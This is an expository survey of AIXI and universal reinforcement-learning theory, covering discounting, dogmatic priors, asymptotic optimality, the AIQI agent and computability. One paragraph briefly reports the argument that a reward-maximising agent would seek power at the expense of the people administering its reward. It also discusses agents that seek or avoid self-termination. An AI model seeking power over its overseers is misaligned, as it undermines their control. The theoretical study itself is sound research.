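Hutter supports his claim that the model is universal by translating familiar problems into it. In sequence prediction, the action is a guess at the next bit, and the reward is 1 if the guess is right. The agent needs no observation, because its guess and reward together reveal the true bit. The guesses don't affect the sequence, so the guess that maximizes the expected next reward also maximizes the expected total reward. An agent that knows μ therefore makes the fewest errors in expectation.

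The known error bound is much weaker for AIXI than for Solomonoff's predictor. On a deterministic sequence of complexity K, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most about K errors. Hutter's bound for AIXI, proved only for an agent that looks one reward ahead, is about 2^K. For a sequence with a complexity of 20 bits, the bounds are about 20 errors for Solomonoff's predictor and about a million for AIXI. AIXI's bound is so large because its hypotheses are programs that respond to guesses with rewards, and Hutter's proof establishes only that each error rules out at least one of them. He suspected that the actual number of errors was also proportional to K, because he had failed to construct a sequence on which AIXI did worse, but he had no proof.

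In a game such as chess, the environment is the opponent together with a referee. The opponent's moves are the observations, and the only reward comes at the end. If the opponent plays perfectly and the agent knows it, the formula reduces to minimax, the standard strategy of choosing the move whose worst outcome is best. Against an opponent with a weakness, the formula gives a strategy that exploits it. AIXI must also learn the rules, and a single game gives it only one piece of useful feedback, after the game is over, so Hutter considers a long series of games. He expects the agent to learn first which moves are legal, then how to put off defeat, and finally, after some lucky wins, what winning is. This account is plausible but informal, and he proves no bound on how many games the learning would take.

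Function minimisation covers any search for the option with the lowest value, such as the cheapest or shortest, when each trial reveals only the value of the option tried. The action is the choice of which option to try, and the reward is minus its value. In Hutter's example, there are two options, each with a value equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The agent tries one and finds that its value is 2. The other has an expected value of 2.5, so an agent that minimises only the next value never tries it. An agent that plans ahead tries it if more than three steps are left. The trial adds 0.5 on average to the value at that step, but afterwards the agent can use the better of the two options, at an expected 1.75 per step instead of 2.

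Hutter proves that the universal version of this agent will test every option on a finite list if its horizon is long enough. He also points out that this achieves little for a problem like the travelling salesman, which asks for the shortest route through a set of towns. Checking every route already solves that problem, though slowly, while AIXI's computation is impossible to carry out. Framing a problem this way is more useful when nobody can write down the function to be optimised, as when the agent has to produce paintings that a particular person likes.

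### How far ahead to look

These examples depend heavily on the horizon m, but the theory doesn't determine its value. Hutter regards the choice of m as the only significant arbitrary element in the model. If the agent's lifetime is known, m should be its last step. Usually the lifetime isn't known, partly because people will run an agent for longer if it does well.

An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead can keep postponing a reward and never receive it. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example in which an agent can claim a single reward that grows while it waits, from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. The agent considers only the current step and the next. At the first step, it plans to claim the larger reward at the second. At the second step, it sees that the third offers still more, so it waits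 again. The same happens at every later step, so it never claims the reward.

This agent is time inconsistent, meaning it abandons its own plans even when nothing unexpected has happened. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes the fault as bad planning, since the agent wrongly anticipates its later actions. AIXI's formula has the same fault when the horizon moves, because every later maximum in it is calculated as if the agent will keep using the same horizon m.

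Discounting is the usual alternative to a cut-off. Geometric discounting multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is below one. With γ = 0.9, the agent in the waiting problem compares 0.67 with 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 at the second step, and waits. At the third step it compares 0.75 with 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and claims the reward, as it would have planned to do from the beginning.

Other discount functions can reverse a preference as time passes. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward t days away by 1 + κt for a constant κ, reproduces this reversal. With κ = 0.2 per day, the $100 is initially worth $14.29 and the $110 is worth $15.28, so the $110 is preferred. Thirty days later they are worth $100 and $91.67, so the preference switches to the $100.

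Lattimore and Hutter prove exactly when such reversals are impossible. Let the agent at age k give weight d(k, t) to a reward at date t. It is time consistent in every environment if and only if

d(k, t) = α_k × d(1, t), for all dates t from k onwards

where α_k is a number that doesn't depend on t. The relative weights of any two future dates must stay the same as the agent grows older. A fixed lifetime passes this test. If the weights depend only on how far away the reward is, geometric discounting is the only function that passes, a result that the economist Robert Strotz had found for his own setting in 1955.

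Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent whose weights are nearly consistent over time, perhaps because of rounding errors, loses little by changing its plans. They also note that game-playing programs with a constant search depth seldom get into serious trouble, presumably because few games reward endless postponement. An agent that knows its weights will change can treat its later selves as other players in a game, and may find it worth giving up some reward to bind them to a plan.

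Geometric discounting requires choosing a fixed time scale of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Hutter also considers weights that depend on the date itself, such as 1/t². These are time-consistent, and they make the agent's effective horizon grow in proportion to its age. He finds this somewhat appealing because people seldom plan much further ahead than they have already lived. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) also favours combining time consistency with a growing horizon. Hutter himself prefers to weight date t by 2^(−K(t)), which makes the horizon grow faster than any computable function.

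The choice of discounting affects whether and when the agent explores. In the earlier example of the risky action, the odds are 2,048 to 1 against the environment where the action is rewarded. An agent with geometric discounting tries it at the first step if 1/(1 − γ) is above 2,048, and otherwise never does. An agent that weights date t by 1/t² avoids it for roughly the first 4,100 steps and then tries it, because by then the rest of its future has enough weight to justify risking one bad step.

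Removing the limit doesn't work. Hutter imagines an agent that can earn l days of holiday by working for √l days in a row, with a reward of 1 for each day of holiday and 0 for each day of work. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. Alternating two days of work with four of rest would give only 72 days of holiday. The longer the lifetime, the longer the agent should work before its first holiday, and an agent with an infinite lifetime would work forever without a reward. Maximising the average reward doesn't help, because a finite number of bad days doesn't change the average over an infinite lifetime, so the agent could waste any finite number of days. These failures occur even when the agent knows the environment perfectly, so they come from the goal rather than from the way AIXI learns.

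### What missing probability means for an agent

As in sequence prediction, ξ is only a semimeasure, because some programs stop printing percepts. A predictor can leave the missing probability as it is or normalise it away, but an agent has to assign it a value, because how much is missing can depend on the action.

AIXI's standard formula counts rewards only while percepts keep coming, so it implicitly assigns a reward of 0 to everything after they stop. The probabilities of the possible next percepts can sum to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, since an agent that receives no percept can take no further action. They prove that each policy's value stays the same if the shortfall is replaced by an equal probability of entering a permanent state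 with a reward of 0.

That zero is harmless only if all other rewards are positive. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment that can illustrate this. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and is safe. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time no percept comes and the interaction ends. The rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 has a value of 1. Always taking action 2 has a value of 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, because the agent receives the t-th reward with probability 1/2^t.

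If we now subtract 3 from both rewards, action 1 gives a reward of −2 and action 2 gives −1. Ordinarily this would lower the value of every policy by the same amount and leave the agent's choice unchanged. Here the values become −2 and −1/3, so the agent prefers action 2, which will probably kill it at once. Martin and colleagues prove that if rewards can't be negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death whenever some other action has a positive value. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, such an agent seeks certain death when it can. They suggest that designers might use negative rewards to make an agent shut itself down once it became capable enough to do so, but concede that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

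An agent that has to learn its environment is also biased towards believing that it is safe. If the agent dies with probability one half at every step under one hypothesis, and never dies under another that is otherwise identical, each step it survives doubles the odds in favour of the safe hypothesis. Ten steps multiply them by 1,024. Only the agent's death would lower the odds, and the agent cannot observe that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero along its actual history, whatever the true danger. The estimate can stay high for actions it has never taken, so an agent that always avoids a cliff can expect to live for ever and still believe that the fall would kill it.

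Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program that stops printing may be a hypothesis that has run out of predictions. They propose to treat the missing probability as ignorance. The agent then considers every way of distributing it among the possible continuations, and values each policy by the distribution that is worst for that policy. They formalize this with the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities don't add up to one.

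If rewards are never negative and 0 is among the possible rewards, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 for ever, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that the result equals the standard value. In that case AIXI behaves the same under both readings. In the example the possible rewards are only 1 and 2. The worst continuation therefore pays 1 for ever, and action 2 becomes the better choice:

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
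|---|---|---|
| Death, with reward 0 from then on | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst possible rewards | 1 | 4/3 |
| Normalisation, which removes the gap | 1 | 2 |

Treating the gap as ignorance has the advantage that adding a constant to all rewards no longer affects the decision. Subtracting 3 from every reward changes the actions' values from 1 and 4/3 to −2 and −5/3, so action 2 is still better. But the answer now depends on which rewards the agent considers possible. Wyeth and Hutter also admit that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, and suggest that someone might find a principled way to normalise instead. In this example, normalisation makes a deadly action look perfectly safe. AIXI could still consider death, though, because its hypotheses also include programs that print a reward of 0 for ever after a fatal action, and those have no gap to remove.

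### Goals other than reward

Wyeth and Hutter study the gap because they want to give AIXI goals other than maximising reward, partly because of the argument that an agent that maximises a reward signal would have reason to seek power, even at the expense of the people who administer the reward. In their version, a utility function u assigns a number to every history, including those that break off, and the agent follows the policy with the highest expected u under the universal mixture. The percepts need not contain a reward. Laurent Orseau's earlier knowledge-seeking agent, which explores because it values surprising observations, fits this scheme.

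If the gap stands for death, the designer has to assign a utility to each unfinished history. The standard agent is the special case in which this utility is the sum of the discounted rewards collected so far. A designer who wanted to shift all rewards below zero without making death attractive could give unfinished histories a lower utility.

Some utility functions leave the agent with no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter describe one that assigns utility 1 − 1/t if the agent first presses a button at step t. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but never pressing gives 0. They rule out such cases by requiring the utility function u to be continuous, which means that a long enough initial part of any history determines its utility to any desired precision. A best policy then always exists. Discounted rewards meet this condition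 because distant rewards hardly count, but the goal of eventually pressing the button, with no deadline, does not.

The utility in this scheme still depends only on the history of the agent's actions and perceptions. A commuter who wanted to be dry, rather than to feel dry, couldn't state that goal directly as a function of this history.

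## In what sense is AIXI optimal, and how much rests on the programming language?

AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected reward under the universal mixture ξ, so it is optimal under ξ by definition. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that AIXI still doesn't earn the most reward in every environment. The mixture also depends on the choice of universal machine, or programming language, so a different language gives a different mixture and a different AIXI. Hutter and others have therefore looked for merits in AIXI that people with different languages would all have to accept.

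### The highest average score

An agent that knew the true environment μ could follow the best policy for μ from the first step. Without that knowledge no agent can be sure of doing so, because a first action that brings rewards in one environment may bring none in another. Averaging over environments gets around this. In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed such an average as a measure of intelligence, which they described as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The score of a policy π is

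Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν), over all environments ν in the class

where V(π, ν) is the value of π in ν, counted from the first step. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, keep all values between 0 and 1 by dividing the discounted total of rewards by the sum of the discount weights. A reward of 0.1 at every step then has a value of 0.1.

In the earlier example, the safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step, while the risky action always gives 1 in an environment of weight 1/8 and always gives 0 in an environment of weight 1/4. Over 100 undiscounted steps, always playing safe adds 1/8 × 0.5 + 1/4 × 0.5, or 0.188, to a policy's score. Trying the risky action once and then always choosing the better action adds 1/8 × 1 + 1/4 × 0.495, or 0.249.

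The value of a policy in a mixture is the weighted average of its values in the member environments, so Υ(π) is the value of π in ξ. AIXI maximises that value and therefore has the highest possible score. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, shows that Bayes-optimality, maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence and what Hutter had earlier called "balanced Pareto optimality" are the same property.

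No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because the class contains an environment that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0. An agent that uses AIXI's predictions to minimise its reward gets the lowest score. AIXI isn't computable, but computable policies can come arbitrarily close to its score. With discounting, rewards after a large enough step k barely affect the score, so a policy can come close by following a table of AIXI's actions for every history of up to k steps. The table would be enormous, and no general method exists for filling it in, but it is finite, so some program contains it.

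### A standard that every policy meets

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI meets this condition. Every environment has a positive weight, so a policy that did at least as well as AIXI everywhere and better somewhere would have a higher weighted average, which is impossible because AIXI maximizes that average. The proof works for any universal machine, so Pareto optimality seems to be a merit that doesn't depend on the language.

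In 2015 Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal. Suppose someone claims that a cleverer policy dominates one that always does nothing. The two policies must choose different actions after some history. A program can output the percepts of that history and then check the agent's next action. If the agent does nothing, the program gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and otherwise it gives 0. The cleverer policy does worse in this environment, so it doesn't dominate the idle one.

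The program needs to contain only one finite history and one action, so it exists even if the policy it favours is uncomputable. Leike later extended the proof to policies that choose at random. For any policy and any rival, the class of all computable environments includes one where the policy does better than the rival. AIXI's Pareto optimality therefore doesn't distinguish it from an agent that does nothing.

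### The cost of changing the language

For prediction, the choice of language matters little in the long run because, as mentioned earlier, switching machines changes complexities by at most a fixed number of bits. The invariance theorem states this for a string x and two universal machines U and W:

K_U(x) ≤ K_W(x) + c

Here c is the length of an interpreter, a program that lets U run programs written for W. The inequality holds because putting the interpreter in front of the shortest program for x on W gives a program that makes U print x, and the shortest program for x on U can't be longer than that. An interpreter that lets W run programs written for U gives the reverse bound, usually with a different constant.

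The same argument applies to hypotheses. If the interpreter is 200 bits long, switching machines lengthens each hypothesis by at most 200 bits. The bound on the number of errors in predicting a deterministic sequence therefore rises by at most 200, even if the sequence never ends. The effect of poor starting weights fades because every new symbol tests all the hypotheses, whatever the predictor expected.

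The effect of an agent's starting weights may never fade. In the earlier calculation, adding ten bits to one program raised the horizon AIXI needs before it tries a risky action from more than 2 steps to more than 2,048. An agent with 1,000 steps left would therefore never try the action on the less favourable machine. It would also never find out that it was wrong, because an agent sees only the results of what it does.

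Leike and Hutter construct an extreme case, which they call the dogmatic prior. In their example, an agent has a left and a right button. Pressing left gives a reward of 0.1. In the true environment, pressing right once raises the reward to 1 per step permanently. But the prior assigns 95 percent of its weight to a dogma, an environment that behaves identically as long as the agent presses left but gives no reward ever again once it presses right.

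| | Weight | Value of always pressing left | Value of pressing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 5% | 0.1 | 1 |
| The dogma | 95% | 0.1 | 0 |
| The mixture | | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The agent presses left, because 0.1 is more than 0.05. It receives 0.1, as both hypotheses predicted, so Bayes' rule leaves the weights at 95 and 5 percent. It therefore faces the same choice at the next step and keeps pressing left forever, earning a tenth of the reward it could have had. As in the earlier case where a failed trial ended all future reward, a longer horizon doesn't help.

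This agent's predictions are wrong only for the action it never takes. Hutter proved that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, and here the estimate is correct from the first step.

In the general theorem, the truth need not be one of two simple hypotheses. Leike and Hutter start with any universal mixture ξ, any computable policy π and any small number ε. They define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π and pays 0 for ever after the first deviation. They then mix ν and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε. An agent that follows π gets the same percepts with the same probabilities from both, so the ratio never changes. Deviating is worth at most

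ε / (1 + ε)

because only the ξ part can pay anything afterwards. Whenever ξ gives the policy a value above ε, following it is the only optimal action. The agent breaks away only if it expects the policy to earn almost nothing, in which case it has little to lose. Setting ε to 1/19 gives the 95 and 5 percent of the example.

The result is still a universal prior, since every environment keeps at least a twentieth of its original weight. The change would barely affect a predictor, because cutting all weights to a twentieth raises its error bound by log₂ 20, or about 4.3 errors over an infinite sequence.

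Leike and Hutter apply this to tasks that one would expect AIXI to master. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess at the next bit, and the favoured policy gets every third bit right. With a dogmatic prior for that policy, AIXI gets a third of the available reward, while guessing by coin toss gets half. An agent that considers only the next reward avoids this problem, because when the favoured guess looks wrong, it has nothing to lose by making another. When AIXI must choose among slot machines, a dogmatic prior can keep it at any machine that pays something.

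For an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is the only optimal one on some universal machine. There is also a machine on which all policies are equally good. If the agent lives m steps and has two actions, this machine reads m extra bits before each program and uses them as a key, with one bit for each step. If the key's bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the program. All keys are equally likely, so the program in effect receives coin tosses, whatever the agent does. Every policy therefore has the same value, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

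### Intelligence relative to a language

The same constructions undermine the Legg–Hutter score. AIXI has the highest score if the test and the agent use the same machine. But Leike and Hutter show, under the heading "Some AIXIs are Stupid", that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can imitate almost any computable policy, including one that scores close to the minimum on a different machine.

AIXI can also be made to score badly by changing the prior used in the test while leaving AIXI itself unchanged. One can define an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever after the action AIXI takes first, and 1 forever after any other first action. A prior that puts 99.9 percent of its weight on this environment is still universal if the rest goes to the ordinary mixture. Under this prior, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999. By a similar argument,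 there is a universal machine on which doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy possible. Hutter, who had himself claimed that AIXI was optimal, concludes with Leike that the score is entirely subjective and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, still use the score in 2026 to explain what they mean by human-level and superhuman AI, with AIXI at the end of the scale, though they say they don't mean this literally. They accept that the choice of machine, which people often dismiss as irrelevant in the limit, may matter in practice. They also mention the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in this one.

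A defender of AIXI can fairly say that nobody would deliberately choose a dogmatic machine, and Leike and Hutter call their own machines unnatural. But that reply needs an account of which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find one as remarkable but unsuccessful. Müller imagined moving at random from one universal machine to another, with moves more likely when they need a shorter interpreter. If the share of time spent at each machine had a stable long-run value, those shares could be used to weight the machines without anyone picking the weights by hand, but he found that no such stable distribution exists.

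One could also choose an ordinary reference machine and accept only machines with short interpreters to and from it. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. Judging by their figures, the rule may also fail to exclude some dogmatic machines. A dogmatic machine with ε = 1/19 can run the reference machine's programs with about five extra bits. In the other direction, the interpreter has to describe the reference machine, the favoured policy and ε. If the policy is as simple as "always press left", this description can be short too. The rule would exclude the machine that scrambles actions, whose key takes one bit for every step of the agent's life, and dogmas about complicated policies, but it would do much less to exclude dogmas about simple ones.

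A symmetric prior also has some appeal. Legg and Joel Veness used one under which a policy of random actions scores exactly one half, which can be achieved by giving every environment the same weight as a twin in which each reward r becomes 1 − r. But this does not remove the dogma. The dogma's twin pays 0.9 for pressing left and 1 forever once the agent presses right, so the first reward of 0.1 rules the twin out, and the agent is back at 95 percent against 5.

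Genewein and colleagues suggest gathering as much data as possible from interesting sources, so that the evidence outweighs the prior. This should help when the data include other people's deviations, but such data can't refute the hypothesis that only this agent is punished.

### Optimality in the long run

If no machine is privileged, one can ask for a guarantee that holds on all of them. The agent may start with poor weights and make mistakes, provided that it ends up acting well. Define its shortfall as the best value still attainable in the true environment, given the history so far, minus the value of the agent's own policy from that point. A policy is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if its shortfall goes to zero in every one of them. Leike distinguishes several versions:

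| Version | What goes to zero | What the agent may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The shortfall itself, with probability one | Fall short by any given amount only finitely often |
| In mean | The expected shortfall | Fall far short, with ever smaller probability |
| Weak | The average of the shortfall over all steps so far, with probability one | Fall far short for an ever smaller share of the time |

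Hutter's main positive result here is the self-optimising theorem. If there are policies whose shortfall goes to zero in every environment in a class, on the histories the agent actually sees, then the shortfall of the Bayes-optimal policy for that class also goes to zero on those histories.

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of recurring states, as long as no action can permanently cut the agent off from any of them and the agent's horizon keeps growing. Exploring such an environment takes a roughly fixed number of steps, which become a negligible fraction of the horizon as it grows. If the horizon stays bounded, a dogmatic prior can trap the agent even in these environments. The theorem doesn't extend to the class of all computable environments, because no policy meets the theorem's condition for that class.

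Leike calls the theorem a source of great confusion because Hutter's statement of it doesn't make clear which policy produces the histories. They may come from a policy other than AIXI's own. AIXI can learn to act well from the histories of a policy that explores thoroughly, but this doesn't mean that AIXI explores enough when it chooses its own actions.

Laurent Orseau proved that it doesn't. An environment can have one action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and another that leads into a corridor with no rewards. The corridor is so long that, on entering, the agent gives almost no weight to rewards beyond its end, and it gets longer on later visits. AIXI's estimates of its own value converge to the truth, so if it kept entering the corridor, it would expect almost no reward on each later visit.

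But this environment is deterministic, and its weight in the mixture never falls below the starting weight w. Staying outside is worth 0.5 there, so AIXI always has an option worth at least w/2. It wouldn't enter a corridor from which it expected less than that, so it must stop entering for good at some step.

Suppose a second environment is identical up to that step, but from then on the entrance to the corridor gives a reward of 1 per step. AIXI never checks the entrance, so it keeps receiving 0.5 per step forever, 0.5 less than it could. Orseau calls this the good enough effect. His result is in one way worse for AIXI than the dogmatic prior, because it doesn't depend on a badly chosen machine. For every universal prior, there is some environment in which AIXI stops exploring too early.

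Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. An environment can change at any time, so an agent that wants to be sure has to keep testing the alternatives, each time for as many steps as future rewards matter to it. If the environment never changes, every test loses reward, and the agent never stops testing. In 2015 Leike and Hutter listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible. A year later Leike stressed that the proof covers only deterministic policies, so a randomized policy might still achieve it.

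Other standards from machine learning are also hard or impossible to meet in this setting. One requires a bound on the number of steps after which the agent is close to optimal with high probability, but Leike thinks that concrete bounds of this kind are probably unattainable for so large a class. Another requires the agent's regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy in hindsight, to grow more slowly than the number of steps. This is impossible in general, since one early mistake can reduce the agent's reward at every later step.

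### Repairs and their price

AIXI explores only as much as its prior makes worthwhile, so one repair is to make it explore more. Lattimore's BayesExp does this by switching between seeking reward and seeking information. At each step it calculates how much it could expect to learn about which environment it is in. If this exceeds a threshold, it follows the most informative policy for a full horizon. Otherwise it takes one step as AIXI would. The threshold falls slowly towards zero. Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal on any universal machine, provided that its horizon grows more slowly than its age. If the horizon grows in proportion to age, no deterministic policy can have this property, because each test takes up too large a share of the agent's life.

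Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between uncertain options, instead draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights. The agent acts for a full horizon as though that environment were the true one, then updates the weights and draws again. The agent with two buttons would have a one in twenty chance of drawing the true environment each time, so it would take twenty draws on average to press the right button and discover the higher reward.

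Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class that contains the true environment. His informal explanation covers environments without randomness. If the agent draws an environment that is too optimistic, it gets lower rewards than expected, and that environment's weight falls. If it draws one that is too pessimistic, it may learn nothing, because the best policy for that environment may never reveal that better rewards exist. But the true environment has positive weight, so the agent eventually draws it, or one much like it, and the higher rewards reduce the weight of the pessimistic environments. Environments with randomness need a different proof, because a low reward may just be bad luck. Leike also shows that Thompson sampling isn't strongly asymptotically optimal, because it never entirely stops making tests that lose reward.

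If the dogma is true, the agent is certain to ruin itself eventually. As long as it presses left, the weights stay at 95 and 5 percent, so each draw carries a 5 percent chance that it will press right. The probability that it is still safe is about 36 percent after 20 draws and about 1 percent after 90. Once it is ruined, its shortfall is zero, because no policy can earn anything. Asymptotic optimality compares the agent only with what is still attainable, so an agent can satisfy it by falling into a trap. Leike and Hutter make the same complaint about BayesExp, which has to take exploratory actions even when it considers them very likely to be disastrous.

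The two kinds of optimality therefore favour different behaviour. If 95 percent is a reasonable probability for the dogma, the agent should obey, because obedience earns 0.1 a step while the explorer's long-run expectation is 5 percent of 1, or 0.05. Bayes-optimality is the better criterion when the prior is good, and asymptotic optimality protects against a bad prior at the risk of irreversible harm. An agent can't tell from the mathematics whether its prior is good. Leike and Hutter ended their paper by asking what a good criterion for general agents would be, and the later proofs don't answer that question.

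The conflict largely disappears if mistakes can be undone. Leike shows that if an environment always allows the agent to recover, and the discounting meets some minor conditions, then an asymptotically optimal agent's average loss of reward per step, compared with the best policy, tends to zero. Thompson sampling has this guarantee in such environments. A commuter who gets wet is dry again by evening, so it is sensible to try the sunglasses now and then to learn. The assumption is much less plausible for an agent that handles explosives, because its mistakes may be permanent.

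### An optimal agent without a model of the world

AIXI, BayesExp and Thompson sampling all work with explicit hypotheses about the environment. Many practical learning programs have no such model. They directly estimate how much reward each action will bring and take the action with the highest estimate. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) give what they describe as the first proof that an agent of this type can be close to optimal in general environments. They call the agent AIQI, for "Universal AI with Q-Induction", where Q is the field's symbol for the value of an action.

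AIQI applies Bayesian induction to its own returns. The return at a step is the discounted sum of the rewards over the next H steps, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and rounded to one of M levels. For each possible action, the agent predicts the probability of each return and calculates the expected return. It usually takes the action with the highest expected return. With a small probability τ it picks an action at random instead, and it never stops doing this.

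The agent can't know the return of an action until H steps later, which makes returns awkward to learn from. Kim and Lee therefore write returns into the history only at every N-th step, where N is at least H, so that the latest return is always complete when the agent needs it. They use N separate predictors, one for each position in the cycle.

Kim and Lee's main theorem is that, for any tolerance ε above zero, suitable settings make AIQI's shortfall eventually stay at or below ε, with probability one. For a tolerance of 0.1 and geometric discounting with γ = 0.9, their formulas allow one random action in a thousand and require 1,000 levels of return, a return horizon of 66 steps and a cycle of 104. The guarantee is slightly weaker than strong asymptotic optimality, because the shortfall need not vanish. But no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can match it for tolerances below 1/4.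 They also show that AIQI's expected reward under ξ eventually comes within ε of the best possible from that point on, so in the long run it nearly meets AIXI's own standard.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail to learn from histories generated by another policy in cases where AIXI would succeed. From such histories, AIQI learns what actions are worth to an agent that keeps following that policy, which can be very different from what they are worth to an agent that acts well afterwards.

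The same method repairs an earlier result about Self-AIXI, an agent that Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Self-AIXI keeps a model of the environment and another of its own behaviour, and uses them to estimate the values of its actions instead of doing a full search. The proof that it becomes optimal relied on assumptions that Cole Wyeth criticised as unjustified. Kim and Lee remove these assumptions by adding random exploration, which leaves the agent permanently slightly short of optimal.

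AIQI's theorem requires a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's prior must give positive weight to the true probabilities of its own returns. Those returns depend on the agent's actions, which depend on its predictions, which depend on the prior. An ordinary class of computable predictors doesn't obviously meet this requirement. Kim and Lee meet it with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that a later section explains. AIXI doesn't have this circularity, because it doesn't have to predict its own actions.

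The theorem holds for any prior with a grain of truth, whatever weights it assigns, so the choice of language stops mattering in the limit. It still affects how long the agent takes to approach that limit, and the theorem puts no bound on that time. The random actions also carry the usual risk of an irreversible mistake. With two buttons and one random action in a thousand, an agent that otherwise always pressed left would press right about once in 2,000 steps, and if the dogma were true, it would receive no rewards after that.

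## How closely can a real computer approximate AIXI?

AIXI's predictions and actions depend on a sum over all programs, which no computer can finish. A computer can still approach parts of the theory with estimates that improve the longer it runs. Researchers have also designed agents and predictors that use sums small enough for a computer to finish, but these have weaker guarantees.

### Why no program can compute M

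The estimate of M(x) rises whenever another program turns out to print x. The difficulty is that a program that hasn't printed x yet might still print it later. On the imaginary machine from the section on prediction, M(111) is 5/32, because the program 011 prints nothing after two ones. If 011 instead printed a third one after a billion years, M(111) would be 9/32, but the estimate would stay at 5/32 until then, just as it does on the original machine.

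Reading a program's code sometimes reveals whether it will ever print another symbol, but no method works for every program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, stops if the answer is "never stops", and loops for ever if the answer is "stops". The checker would be wrong about that program. The same argument applies to printing another symbol.

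No algorithm can compute M, even by a shortcut that avoids checking programs one by one. Leike and Hutter (2015) show this in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, using Putnam's construction. If M were computable, some program, say of 1,000 bits, could print a sequence that M never predicts better than a coin toss. By dominance, M must give every initial part of the program's output a probability of at least 2^(−1000). But M gives the first 1,001 bits a probability of at most 2^(−1001), which is a contradiction.

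### What a computer can approach

Quantities that no program can compute still differ in how hard they are to approach. Logicians rank them on a scale called the arithmetical hierarchy, and these are the levels that matter here:

| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| Computable (Δ₁) | A program gives the answer to any requested precision and then stops |
| Lower semicomputable (Σ₁) | A program gives estimates that rise towards the answer, but not how far they still have to rise |
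| Limit computable (Δ₂) | A program gives estimates that may go up and down but eventually settle, with no signal that they have settled |
| Δ₃ | The estimates settle only if the program can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem |
| Δ₄ | The program needs a stronger oracle, which solves the halting problem for programs that already have a Δ₃ oracle |

M(x) is lower semicomputable, and the predictions M(1 | x) are limit computable. Leike and Hutter prove that neither belongs to an easier level. Normalised predictions are also limit computable. Removing every program that ever stops printing would eliminate the missing probability at its source, but it makes the problem harder, because a computer would have to establish that a program keeps printing for ever. A finite stretch of output can't confirm this, and a program that has gone silent may still print again.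 On at least one universal machine, the resulting mixture isn't even limit computable.

AIXI has two further difficulties, which Leike and Hutter (2015) analyse in *On the Computability of AIXI*. One is that actions can tie. If taking the umbrella and taking the sunglasses have exactly the same value, which one has the slightly higher estimate may keep changing for ever. A program that always picks the action with the higher estimate might then never settle on either. Ties aren't a problem for an agent that accepts any action within a small amount ε of the best. For example, it can keep its current choice until another action looks better by at least ε/2, so it stops switching once the estimates are accurate enough.

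The other difficulty is in Hutter's original definition of value for an infinite horizon. It adds up the rewards in all histories that last for m steps, then lets m grow without limit. A history in which the percepts eventually stop therefore contributes nothing, not even the rewards received before they stop. If one action brings a reward of 1, after which the percepts stop, and another brings 0.01 followed by zeros for ever, the agent prefers the second. Calculating the value also requires knowing which programs keep printing for ever.

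Leike and Hutter instead count every reward that arrives, whether or not the percepts later stop. If no reward is negative, the estimated total can only rise as the computer looks further ahead, which makes the value limit computable. Their upper bounds on the difficulty of each agent are:

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows a computable environment | Limit computable | Computable |
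| AIXI with a finite lifetime | Δ₃ | Limit computable |
| AIXI with discounting, original definition | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |
| AIXI with discounting, counting every reward | Δ₃ | Limit computable |

The first row assumes that the percepts never stop. The original definition makes the problem harder, because on some universal machine no limit-computable policy is close to optimal by that definition.

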